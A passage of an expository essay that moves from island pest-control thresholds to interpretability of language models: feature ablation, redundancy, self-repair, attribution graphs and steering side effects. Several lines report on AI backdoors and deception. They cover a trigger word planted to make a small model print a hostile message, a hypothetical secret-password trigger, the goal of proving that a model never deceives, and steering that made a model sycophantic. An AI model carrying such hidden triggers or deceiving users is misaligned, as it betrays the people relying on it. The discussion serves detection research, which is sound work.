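| 60% | −0.21 | 100% |

The population begins to shrink when rats destroy about 40 percent of nests, more than ten times the current rate. Rats have reached comparable levels elsewhere. On Kure Atoll in the Pacific, which had no cats, rats caused 89 to 100 percent of the yearly losses of tropicbird nestlings.

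Plein and colleagues set their limit for the same bird as a number of rats, but that number was very uncertain. A limit based on failed nests is easier to use because cameras can measure nest failures directly. Monitoring nests would also show whether rats were eating more eggs without becoming more numerous.

Willacy and colleagues suggest starting rat control if the rate stays above 40 percent for, say, five years, or as soon as it reaches 60 percent in a single year. The lower threshold requires several years of data because a sample of 50 nests could easily give a figure of 40 percent in one year when the true rate is 30, and reacting to every high count would waste money. The higher threshold requires only one year because waiting five years would mean losing about 65 percent of the birds at a true rate of 60 percent, compared with about 5 percent at 40 percent.

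The two triggers work less well for losses that fall between them. If rats destroyed 50 percent of nests every year, neither trigger would be met until the fifth year, when almost 40 percent of the birds could already be gone. An additional trigger, such as the loss of 50 percent of nests two years in a row, would detect this much sooner.

The limit also depends on how many nests fail for other reasons. In the simulations, when rats destroy 40 percent of nests, the total failure rate is about 75 percent. If goshawks, crabs or hungry parents leaving their nests caused another 10 percent of nests to fail, the population would start to shrink when rats took only about 30 percent. Managers therefore need to record why nests fail and revise the limit if the other causes change.

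Macquarie's managers planned to respond to an increase in rabbits with more virus, but they had no substitute when production of the virus ended. Rabbit numbers rose about fivefold between 2001 and the peak, so at a steady rate they would have doubled by about 2003. If managers had set that doubling as the trigger for planning, they would have started at least a year earlier. Relief would still have been slow, because the combined operation needed about 30 permits and approvals, ten component plans and hundreds of tonnes of bait. The first complete bait drop came more than six years after planning started.

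## What tests of single features in a neural network measure and miss

Managers can remove a pest from an island only once, and they rarely have a matching island for comparison. Researchers who study artificial neural networks can switch off one part, rerun the network on exactly the same input and then restore the part. They can also try every combination of two parts, which nobody could do with the cats and the virus on Macquarie Island. But they often test only one part at a time, which can mislead them much as a model of one pest and one native species can mislead a manager.

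### How a language model computes

A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. It represents each token as a long list of numbers, which passes through a series of layers. Each layer computes an output from the current numbers and adds it to them. Researchers call the running total the residual stream.

A layer has two main parts, its attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The attention heads copy information between tokens. For example, they can copy a name from the start of a sentence to the place where the model uses it. The MLP transforms the numbers for each token separately, using simple units called neurons. After the last layer, the model rescales the total and converts it into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable.

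Every layer adds to the same total, so a part of the network can influence the prediction in two ways. Its output goes directly into the final total, and that output is also an input to later layers, where it changes what they add.

### Features and the hope of listing them all

Single neurons are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction, a pattern of activity across many neurons.

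A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to pick out these directions. In the standard form, which *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) sets out, an encoder turns the activity *x* of one layer into a much longer list of feature activities, and a decoder tries to reconstruct *x* from that list. Training minimizes

‖x − decoder(encoder(x))‖² + λ‖encoder(x)‖₁.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the sizes of the feature activities, multiplied by a constant, λ. It penalizes the autoencoder for using many features at once. Some versions instead fix the number of active features. The autoencoders in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, use 64 per token. Researchers then label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

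Some researchers hoped to use such features to certify that a model is safe. In *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), Chris Olah wrote that he wanted to support claims such as "a model will never manipulate us". Ordinary testing measures average behavior on a sample of inputs, but a claim like this covers every input, including inputs unlike those in the sample. He suggested that a complete set of features might provide "a hook to enumerate over", though he called the idea vague and highly speculative. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) calls this goal "enumerative safety" and describes it as an ambitious dream.

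A list of a model's features would not be enough to guarantee that the model won't deceive its users. A model that can summarize a crime novel presumably needs a feature for deception, so finding one proves little. A guarantee would have to show that the feature never helps the model deceive its users, which depends on how other features use it. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* questions the assumption, often made in work on autoencoders, that people can understand each feature in isolation.

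It is also unclear whether current methods find the right features. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a feature for punctuation may split into separate features for commas, periods and question marks, leaving none for punctuation in general. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that many features in transcoders, a related tool trained to imitate what an MLP does to its input, were effectively single neurons. The other features did not help explain the model's local behavior and were less likely to reappear when the researchers retrained the transcoder from a different random start.

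### Direct and total effects of a feature

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) defines direct and total effects in a neural network the same way they are defined for an island. A researcher can estimate a part's direct effect without rerunning the network by calculating how much the part's output adds to a logit. Ablation measures the total effect because later parts can change their output in response.

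A researcher ablates an autoencoder feature by subtracting its contribution from the layer's activity and running the rest of the network. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) writes the effect as g(h − a) − g(h), where *h* is the activity, *a* is the feature's contribution and *g* is everything the network computes afterwards.

An invented example shows how far the two measurements can differ. Feature *A* lowers the output *y*, but it also suppresses a later feature *M*, which lowers the output twice as strongly:

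y = 2 − A − 2M, where M = max(0, 1 − A).

*A* plays the part of the cats, *M* the rats and *y* the birds.

| | A | M | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A ablated, M held fixed | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| A ablated, M free to respond | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The direct effect of ablating *A* is a gain of 0.5, but *M* also grows, which subtracts 1.0, so the total effect is a loss of 0.5. A researcher who looked only at the direct effect would get the wrong sign, though the size would be correct. Ablation gives the correct answer because it includes the path through *M*.

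The effect on *y* also depends on how much *A* changes. If *A* starts at 1.5, then *M* is 0 and *y* is 0.5. Lowering *A* to 1 raises *y* to 1, but lowering it to 0 reduces *y* to 0. A researcher who measured the effect of a tiny change in *A* and scaled it up would predict that ablation raises *y* to 2. Some common methods use this shortcut because running a separate ablation for every part is slow.

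Researchers also have to choose what value to put in a part's place. Zero is the simplest choice, but Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found that it gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts rely on a typical level of activity. The team used an average value instead. In the invented example, if the average value of *A* were 0.5, replacing *A* with its average would change nothing on the input in the table. A third method, resample ablation, inserts the part's value from another input.

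### Redundancy and other interactions

Ablating one feature may not reveal its role if another feature has the same effect. Suppose *y* is the larger of two features, *f*₁ and *f*₂, and both equal 1. Ablating either one leaves *y* at 1, but ablating both reduces it to 0.

With 1 for an intact feature and 0 for an ablated one, the interaction, or non-additive part of the joint effect, is

y(1,1) − y(1,0) − y(0,1) + y(0,0).

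It corresponds to *d* for the cats and the virus on Macquarie Island.

| f₁, f₂ | y = f₁ + f₂ | y = max(f₁, f₂) | y = f₁ · f₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Interaction | 0 | −1 | +1 |

When *y* is the product of the two features, ablating either one removes the whole output. If the output was 1, single ablations would therefore measure an effect of 1 for each feature, and these effects would add up to 2.

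The total effect of a feature does contain the interaction, but a single ablation cannot separate it from the rest. Rearranging the formula gives

y(1,1) − y(0,1) = [y(1,0) − y(0,0)] + interaction.

Ablating *f*₁ measures the left side. The bracket is the effect of *f*₁ when *f*₂ is absent. For the maximum, the equation gives 0 = 1 − 1, and for the product, it gives 1 = 0 + 1. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves the same relation for language models, with everything that bypasses the part under test in place of *f*₂.

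A backup can be even harder to find. Suppose that *y* is the larger of *f*₁ and half of *f*₂. When both features are 1, neither slightly changing *f*₂ nor removing it affects *y*, so *f*₂ looks the same as a feature with no connection to the output. Once *f*₁ is removed, *y* is 0.5 and depends entirely on *f*₂. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that a backup and an irrelevant part can be identical in their activity, in the effect of small changes and in the effect of ablation, in which case no score based on those three measurements can tell them apart.

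Testing pairs can also fail. If *f*₁, *f*₂ and *f*₃ are three copies of the same feature, removing any two leaves the output intact, so the formula gives an interaction of 0 for every pair while the third copy is present.

These cases matter for enumerative safety. If either of two features is enough to produce a harmful answer, ablating them one at a time will suggest that neither is responsible. If the answer requires both, activating either one alone will not produce it.

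### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

The best-known example of redundancy comes from GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 144 attention heads. Wang and colleagues studied how it completes sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to". They measured performance by subtracting the logit of the wrong name (Tom) from the logit of the right name (Anna). The difference averaged 3.56.

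The researchers traced most of this behavior to 26 heads. Three of them, the "name movers", copy the right name to the end of the sentence and had the largest positive direct effects on the answer. When the researchers ablated all three at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent, as other heads contributed more. They selected the eight heads with the largest direct effects after the ablation and called them backup name movers, although only four closely resembled the originals.

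The 26 heads still achieved 87 percent of the full model's performance with every other head ablated, so they seemed to explain the behavior well. The researchers then searched for groups of heads whose removal affected the 26-head version and the full model differently. In the worst case, the two differed by 3.09, almost as much as the original logit difference.

Gong and colleagues repeated the ablation and found a somewhat larger drop in the logit difference, from 2.57 to 2.29, or 11 percent. The direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. To test whether this increase was keeping the logit difference up, they ablated the name movers again while holding the backups at their original outputs. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57, only about half of the increase in the backups' contribution, so other parts of the model had probably adjusted as well.

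Ablating the name mover heads and the backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Tests of single heads in the intact model gave little sign of this. The best score from those tests ranked a backup above another head 66.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Comparing each head's effect before and after removing the name movers raised this to 94.1 percent.

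Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured how much of a component's effect interactions can hide, using 1,000 pairs of sentences, each an ordinary sentence and a version altered to contain three unrelated names. Inserting one name mover head's output from the ordinary sentence into a run on the altered sentence raised the logit difference by 2.58. Removing that output from a run on the ordinary sentence lowered it by only 0.29. The interaction, which is the second effect minus the first, was −2.28 (the figures are rounded). The head ranked first of 144 by the first measure and twelfth by the second.

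Interactions can also reverse the sign of an effect. Ablating the 118 heads outside the 26 lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the 26 were intact but raised it by 1.08 when the 26 were also ablated. As a result, ablating every head lowered the logit difference by 3.68, less than the 4.75 from ablating the 26 alone.

The same study complicates the account of the backups. Three of the four that most resemble name movers had about the same total effect whether or not the name movers were present, while another backup's total effect rose from 0.05 to 0.31. Wang and colleagues chose the backups by their direct effects, which may explain the disagreement. A direct or total effect alone is weak grounds for calling a head a backup.

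### The Hydra effect and self-repair

GPT-2 small is tiny, and completing sentences with one of two names is an artificial task. McGrath and colleagues looked for the same behavior in a language model with 7 billion parameters, using 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport an athlete plays. They ablated one whole attention layer at a time by replacing its output with outputs from other prompts.

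In some cases a later attention layer contributed more after the ablation, a response known as the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which often lower the logit of the leading answer, also lowered it less. For layers in the middle of the model, the two responses together restored about 70 percent of the drop in the logit. Ablating a middle layer that directly contributed 1 to the logit would therefore reduce the logit by only about 0.3.

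Wang and colleagues suspected that backups arise from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. The model in the Hydra study was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the only cause. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training might sometimes break parts of a network by accident and so favor networks that still work without those parts.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) tested individual attention heads on ordinary text in models of several sizes and families. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit when a head is ablated, minus the change in that head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5), or 0.3.

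Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly between tokens, even for the same head. On some tokens the repair exceeded the contribution lost, so removing a head that directly favored the correct token improved the prediction. The sign of the effect reversed in the same way in the example with *A* and *M*.

Some self-repair needs no response from any head or neuron. Before it calculates the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number that reflects its overall size. Ablating a head often makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by less and everything that remains counts for more. If *r* is the old divisor over the new one, and no other part responds, then

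change in logit = (r − 1) × original logit + r × change in direct effect.

Suppose that the original logit is 10, the head directly contributed 0.5 and *r* is 1.02 (invented numbers). The logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5, so rescaling alone has offset 0.19 of the loss.

Rushing and Nanda estimated that rescaling might account for 30 percent of self-repair. Self-repair also depends on the replacement value. On the tokens where one head mattered most, *r* was above 1 every time they set the head's output to zero, but only 91 percent of the time when they replaced it with an output from other text. Rescaling doesn't explain the backups in GPT-2 small, however. When Gong and colleagues kept the divisor fixed, the backups' effect still grew about 80 percent as much.

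### Dormant backups or constant opposition

A part of the network that compensates for an ablation may become active only afterward, or it may have been opposing the ablated part all along and now have less to oppose. The ablation shows that the compensating part's contribution has risen, but not which of these happened. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, tried to distinguish the two cases by removing a signal gradually.

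Researchers asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral) to judge whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. They varied the signal in these neurons, λ, from 1 (intact) through 0 (no information about the verdict) to −1 (the signal for the opposite verdict). At each value, they measured how much other neurons and directions later in the network contributed to the verdict.

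Of the 81 they tested, 68 had contributions that changed with the signal along roughly a straight line:

contribution = baseline + γλ.

In 52 of these neurons, γ was negative, so they counteracted the signal. In an invented example with a baseline of 0.5 and a γ of −1.5, the neuron contributes −1 in the intact model and 0.5 when the signal is removed. A researcher who saw only those two numbers might conclude that a backup had switched on, even though the neuron followed the same linear relationship in both cases.

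The researchers fitted lines to the contributions at λ = 1, 0 and −1, and these lines also predicted the contributions halfway between those values fairly well. This is evidence against a sudden switch, but an average over many prompts could look smooth even if the neuron switched on at a different point for each prompt. The researchers had also chosen neurons and directions linked to words for truth and falsity, so the result of 52 out of 81 is weak evidence of how common such opposition is elsewhere in a model.

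Ahmad and colleagues argue that constant opposition explains self-repair in general, whereas Rushing and Nanda had doubted that it has any single explanation. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) gives some support to that doubt. The study removed ten retrieval heads, one at a time, from the model Pythia-410M. As more were removed, backup heads contributed more, and other heads that had been suppressing the answer gradually stopped doing so. When the study instead cut only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to selected backup heads, the backup heads' contributions did not increase. The backup heads were apparently responding to changes elsewhere in the network, so a direct link between two parts would not explain their response.

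A researcher can detect constant opposition in the intact model, and Ahmad and colleagues could partly predict its strength from the network's weights. A fully dormant backup, however, would stay hidden until someone removed the part it replaces.

### How far this applies to newer models and to features

Interactions also appear in newer models, but their importance depends a lot on the task. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked heads by the effect of removing each one from an ordinary run and by the effect of restoring each one to an altered run. Without interactions, the two rankings would match. In GPT-2 small, they almost matched on a grammar task where the inputs differed only in whether one word was singular or plural (correlation 0.996). On the name task, the correlation was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 medium. Tests of single heads can therefore work well when the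 two inputs are nearly identical.

Gong and colleagues found signs of backups in eight other models. In all eight, adding heads that became more important after a removal improved an incomplete explanation more than adding random heads did. In a tougher comparison, with other heads of the same type, the chosen heads did better in only five models. Across twelve further tests, growth in a head's importance had an average rank correlation of just 0.12 with the amount of repair the head did, so it was a poor guide to which heads mattered most.

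Most of this evidence concerns heads and layers, which are much coarser than features. McGrath and colleagues asked in 2023 whether there is a Hydra effect for features, and noted that a later layer might restore the logit without restoring the features the ablated layer had supplied. Ahmad and colleagues studied neurons and directions, which are closer in scale but are not autoencoder features. Direct tests of compensation between autoencoder features seem scarce.

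There are good reasons to expect a network to compensate when a single feature is removed. Rescaling responds to any change in the size of the residual stream, though removing one of 64 active features would usually change the size less than removing a whole head. A neuron that opposes a signal should also respond when a researcher subtracts the feature that carries it. An autoencoder never reconstructs a layer's activity perfectly, so the part it misses stays in the network after the ablation and may contain some of the same information.

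Interactions between features also depend on how the autoencoder divides up the network's activity. Suppose a later neuron outputs 1 whenever its input is at least 0.5, and one autoencoder represents an input of 1 as two features of 0.5 each. Ablating either feature changes nothing, but ablating both reduces the output to 0, so the interaction is −1. A second autoencoder might represent the same input as one feature with a value of 1. Ablating that feature reduces the output to 0, and there is no second feature for it to interact with. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* notes that one autoencoder's feature may be split across several in another, in which case no single feature in the second can reproduce the original ablation.

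## Testing neural network features together

Testing whether two features interact on one input takes four runs of a network, one for each combination of intact and ablated features. The number of pairs is the main obstacle. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic extracted up to 10 million features from a small language model. Ten million features make about 50 trillion pairs. At 1,000 runs a second, ablating every pair on a single input would take about 1,600 years.

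However, only about 100 of the features are active on a typical token. These make 4,950 pairs, which would take five seconds to test, so most methods consider only the features that are active on the input. The number of combinations still grows quickly with larger groups and longer prompts. A hundred features make 161,700 groups of three, and a prompt of 50 tokens has about 5,000 active features, which make 12.5 million pairs.

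Testing only pairs of active features misses features that other features are suppressing. In Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. The "can't answer" features are therefore inactive on a question about Michael Jordan, and no active pair includes them, even though ablating the Jordan features might activate them. Similarly, rats on Buck Island suppressed the mice, which nobody detected until the rats were gone. Ameisen and colleagues found the suppressed features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". They also suggest ablating active features one at a time and noting which inactive ones switch on, which would take only about 100 runs per token.

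Pairs of features that are rarely active together are harder to find. If a model behaved badly only when a secret password appeared next to a certain kind of request, tests on ordinary text would never activate the features for the password and the request at once.

### Removing groups of features

In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) measured how well the effects of removing single features predict the effect of removing several together. They used three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and six tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active autoencoder features at one layer and token, removed random subsets of them and left the rest of the activity unchanged.

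Sixteen features have 65,536 subsets. The researchers ran 384 of these for each prompt, used 256 to fit a formula and tested it on the other 128. The formula was

output = c + Σ bᵢsᵢ + Σ bᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ,

where *s* is 1 for an intact feature and 0 for an ablated one. The additive version leaves out the last sum, which has one term for each of the 120 pairs.

The additive version ranked the unseen subsets almost correctly, with an average correlation of 0.978 between the predicted and actual rankings. Adding the pairs raised the average to 0.996. For verb agreement in the model Mistral-7B, the additive version typically left 2 percent of the variation in output unexplained. When the researchers described the same activity using 16 arbitrary directions instead of the autoencoder's features, the additive version left 12 percent unexplained. The autoencoder's features were closer to additive than the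 arbitrary directions in all 18 combinations of model and task.

This is good evidence that features combine simply, but it does not justify testing them one at a time in an intact network. Suppose again that the output is the larger of two features, both equal to 1. Ablating either one in the intact network changes nothing, because the other keeps the output at 1. In random subsets, the other feature is missing half the time, so the additive formula gives each feature an effect of 0.5 and explains two-thirds of the variation.

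Testing random subsets of features also reveals an interaction among three copies of a feature. Ablating pairs in the intact network would miss this interaction. The third copy is absent from half of the subsets, and in those subsets the other two behave as a redundant pair.

The 2 percent is a share of the variation caused by removing those 16 features, so it does not mean that the features explain 98 percent of the model's behavior. All the other features stayed in place, as did the part of the activity that the autoencoder could not reconstruct. Comparing the additive and pairwise formulas took about a million runs, each from the chosen layer onward, to cover 16 features at a time on 2,700 prompts.

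Experiments on features with related meanings have found stronger interactions. *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that ablating a model's top two French features together harmed its predictions of French text by more than the sum of the separate effects, at least in some layers. The effects on Spanish and Japanese text were roughly additive, but the Japanese result is weak evidence because neither feature affected Japanese much.

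*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports the opposite interaction in a model of gene activity in single cells. In tests of 20 pairs of features from the same biological pathways, every pair had a smaller combined effect than the sum of the two features' separate effects, with a median ratio of 0.74. Related features can evidently reinforce or replace each other, so a researcher who chooses related pairs will probably find more interaction than one who chooses pairs at random.

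### Shapley-type interaction scores

The effect of a pair of features depends on which other features are present. Shapley-type scores deal with this by averaging the pair's effect over many sets of other features. They are based on the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a payoff among players according to what each one adds, averaged over every order in which they could join the game.

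The Shapley-Taylor index extends this idea to pairs. A researcher puts the features in a random order and keeps only those that come before both members of the pair. The researcher then calculates the pair's interaction from four runs, with neither member added, each added alone, and both added. The pair's score is the average over many random orders. Each feature also gets a score for its effect alone, and all the scores add up to the total effect of the features.

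With three copies of a feature, where any one is enough to produce an output of 1, each copy scores 1 and each pair scores −2/3. The scores add up to the correct total, 3 − 2 = 1. But they spread a three-way redundancy over the pairs, so a reader could mistake it for three partial overlaps. Averaging can also hide an interaction completely if two features reinforce each other against some backgrounds and oppose each other against others.

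Each added feature doubles the number of runs needed for an exact calculation, so researchers sample some of the orders or use a measure that takes less computation. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) fits decision trees to the results of sampled runs and calculates the scores from the trees. This takes fewer runs, but the scores can only be as accurate as the trees.

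*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) compares sampled Shapley-Taylor scores with a measure that needs much less computation, using a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories. A crosscoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder but learns one set of features for several layers at once. For each MLP neuron, the second measure finds the feature with the strongest influence and counts the influence of all the others as interaction. The computation it needs grows only in proportion to the number of features, and ablations based on the two measures gave similar results.

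In the layer tested, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 10 percent of the performance that the full set of features had recovered. Interaction between features may not explain all of the loss, because a neuron that only added ten equal inputs would also lose most of its output if nine of them were removed.

The researchers then retrained the crosscoder with a penalty for interactions. The strongest features now preserved 63 percent of the performance, and a stronger penalty left the features about as easy to label as before. Some of the interaction therefore came from how the first crosscoder had divided up the network's activity. With the stronger penalty, however, the full set of features recovered only half as much performance as the original set in the same layer.

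Both measures stop at the output of the MLP neurons, so they miss compensation in later layers. They may still help find hidden behavior. In a version of the model trained to print a hostile message after a trigger word, the trigger had unusually high interaction scores, even though the crosscoder's training data did not include it. This result is promising, but it comes from one artificial backdoor in a tiny model.

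### Attribution graphs

Attribution graphs show how features affect one another, so a researcher does not have to ablate every pair. Ameisen and colleagues first train a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and helps reproduce the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. For a given prompt, they replace the MLPs with these features and add error nodes for whatever the features fail to reproduce. They also freeze the attention patterns and the rescaling in the normalization layers, which makes the connections between features linear.

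The effect of one feature on another is then the first feature's activity multiplied by the weight of the connection. A feature's input is the sum of the effects of all the features connected to it. Features can still interact, because a feature becomes active only if its input exceeds a threshold. Suppose a feature has a threshold of 4 and receives 3 from one feature and 2 from another, so its activity is 5. The graph shows contributions of 3 and 2, but ablating either source reduces the activity from 5 to 0.

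Finally, the researchers remove the least influential parts of the graph and test what remains by changing features in the original model. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one set of features computes the last digit and another estimates the size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, so only the last digit was wrong. In most of their case studies, suppressing features had the effect that the graph predicted. However, the researchers usually chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect, which made agreement more likely.

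The method leaves a lot unexplained. When features replaced all the MLPs in the small model, the modified model chose the same next token as the original on only 50 percent of test prompts. The test excluded prompts on which the original was very confident, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. The features' average reconstruction error was about 11.5 percent in the small model and 21.7 percent in Haiku. Cutting a graph to a tenth of its nodes typically loses another 20 percent of the behavior it explains.

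Error nodes make each graph reproduce the model's output exactly, but nobody can interpret them. In one test, Haiku refused a disguised request for a program that steals passwords. Almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what led to the refusal.

One feature's influence on another is the sum of all the paths between them, ignoring whether each effect is positive or negative. A direct gain and an indirect loss that cancel out in the network would add up to a high influence score. Over 20 prompts, this influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature, but that comparison also ignores whether effects are positive or negative. The correlation therefore does not test whether the graphs get the direction of a total effect right, which is the main difficulty in predicting mesopredator release.

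Training the transcoder takes most of the compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate 210 hours on an H100, a specialized AI chip, for 2 million features in a model with 2 billion parameters, and 3,844 hours for 5 million features in a model with 9 billion. After that, the compute needed for a graph grows with the number of active features, not the number of pairs. A prompt with 5,000 active features needs about 5,000 backward passes through the network, instead of 12.5 million ablations.

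### Extending the graphs to attention

Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph cannot show why an attention head copied information from one word and not another. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and the word "Aunt" appears again later, Haiku predicts "Sally". The original graph shows only that the prediction came from the earlier "Sally".

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in this step. An attention head gives each earlier token a score that depends on both that token and the current one. If both tokens are written as sums of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs,

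score = Σ qᵢkⱼwᵢⱼ + terms for biases and errors,

where *q* and *k* are the activities of features at the current and earlier tokens and *w* is the head's weight for the pair. With 100 active features at each token, one head has 10,000 such terms for every pair of tokens. The researchers rank them by size. They also calculate how much each head contributes to every connection in the graph.

In the example, the heads that copied "Sally" responded partly to features for the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers suppressed these features at the word "Sally" in 3 to 10 percent of the model's heads, Haiku began to predict common names for aunts instead. When they also froze the attention of all the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many heads, apparently because other heads had been compensating within the same run.

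Kamath and colleagues don't report what share of attention their method explains overall. How much a head attends to one token depends on the scores of the others, so a full explanation also has to cover the tokens that scored lower. In a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the method showed that heads attended to a "correct answer" feature, but error nodes hid part of how the model had recognized the right answer. Listing every pair of features is also laborious. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) instead look for a few interpretable components that produce high attention scores.

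### Side effects of changing one feature

Researchers can strengthen a feature as well as ablate it. In steering, they add a feature's direction to the network's activity, or subtract it, to change the model's behavior. If features acted independently, steering one would change little else.

In practice, steering one feature often changes much else. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) describes steering single features in a model that writes reports on chest X-rays. Across 7,906 X-ray studies, steering produced more unintended changes than intended ones, though the results varied greatly between features. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, steered 300 features in each of four models and found that statistics collected beforehand could partly predict which features would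 have the fewest side effects. The most useful statistics differed between models, so a rule learned on one may not work on another.

An overall benchmark score can hide side effects. *CorrSteer* (2025) steers a model with features whose activity correlates with correct answers. The table shows how one version of the method and ordinary fine-tuning (further training) changed Gemma-2 2B's answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

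| | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering with features | 697 | 182 | 515 |
| Fine-tuning | 1,616 | 1,108 | 508 |

Steering and fine-tuning improved the score by almost the same amount, but fine-tuning made six times as many correct answers wrong. On the harder MMLU-Pro, the same version of steering corrected 51 answers and made 40 correct answers wrong.

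The choice of benchmark also matters. *SteeringSafety* (2025) tested several ways of steering and found that reasoning scores changed by less than 2 percent in every case. But steering a model to refuse fewer requests also made it more sycophantic, which a reasoning test would not have detected.

In the broadest survey, *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), Ong, Sim and colleagues steered three models toward about 50 behaviors each, such as being concise or taking initiative, and had another model score the answers for 67 behaviors. Between 33 and 50 percent of the tested pairs of steered and scored behaviors showed a significant side effect. The typical size was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, compared with about 0.007 for steering in a random direction. Each behavior's steering direction came from the difference between prompts that encouraged the behavior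 and prompts that discouraged it, so it may combine several autoencoder features.

Steering one feature often affected a second feature differently from how steering the second affected the first. In one model, steering toward thoroughness made answers more open about uncertainty, but steering toward openness about uncertainty made them less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18 to 26 percent had effects of opposite sign. No measure of how similar two features' directions are can predict these differences, because the similarity is the same whichever feature comes first.

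The effect of combining several steering directions is much harder to predict than the effect of ablating several features. Ma and colleagues tested 1,024 combinations of 16 features from *CorrSteer* on 1,400 MMLU-Pro questions. The additive formula left 64 percent of the variation unexplained, and adding a term for each pair of features reduced this to 39 percent. Some of the remaining 39 percent may be fitting error, since the researchers estimated 137 coefficients from 512 combinations.

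The size of the change probably explains part of the contrast. When Ma and colleagues removed only half of each feature's contribution, the effects became closer to additive in eight of nine settings. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that suppressing any two of three features together ruined a model's explanation of an engine, but so did suppressing any one of them twice as hard. The total strength of the suppression may have mattered more than which features were combined.

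### Can features explain a network?

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that researchers should give much less priority to explaining networks part by part. They regard a large network as a complex system, in which many weak, nonlinear connections produce behavior that the parts don't show separately. Meteorologists, similarly, forecast the weather without following every molecule. Hendrycks and Hiscott also doubt that anyone could compress a terabyte-sized model into an explanation short enough for a person to understand. Any explanation that short would leave out unusual cases, where many of the risks lie.

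They add that the field has a poor record. For example, sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. These critics prefer to study patterns of activity across many neurons and use them to control behavior directly, an approach called representation engineering. As support, they point out that models often keep the same general behavior after losing entire layers.

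The best argument for features is that an explanation does not have to cover the whole model. Explaining how Haiku adds two numbers does not require explaining how it writes French. Only a small fraction of features are active on any token, and Ma and colleagues found that the effects of the strongest ones nearly add up. Including pairs removed most of the additive formula's errors in ranking the subsets. Better features may reduce the problem further, as the crosscoder with an interaction penalty did. Even the many side effects that Ong and colleagues measured were less chaotic than they might seem, since one pattern, a trade-off between long and short answers, accounted for about 64 percent of the variation.

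Both sides can be right about different uses, because near-additive effects are enough to explain many ordinary answers, but a safety guarantee depends on the exceptions. Ma and colleagues measured how far the best subset according to the additive formula fell short of the truly best one. In two models, this shortfall was about twice as large on the least additive tenth of prompts as on the most additive tenth, and in the third it was about five times as large. Their prompts were ordinary tasks, so the same measurement on attempted jailbreaks or hidden triggers would be better evidence about safety.

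The amount that features leave out matters as much as how they combine. The effects of the features in a graph could be perfectly additive while an error node produced the dangerous behavior. Haiku's refusal of the disguised request clearly shows this gap and supports Hendrycks and Hiscott's warning about unusual cases.

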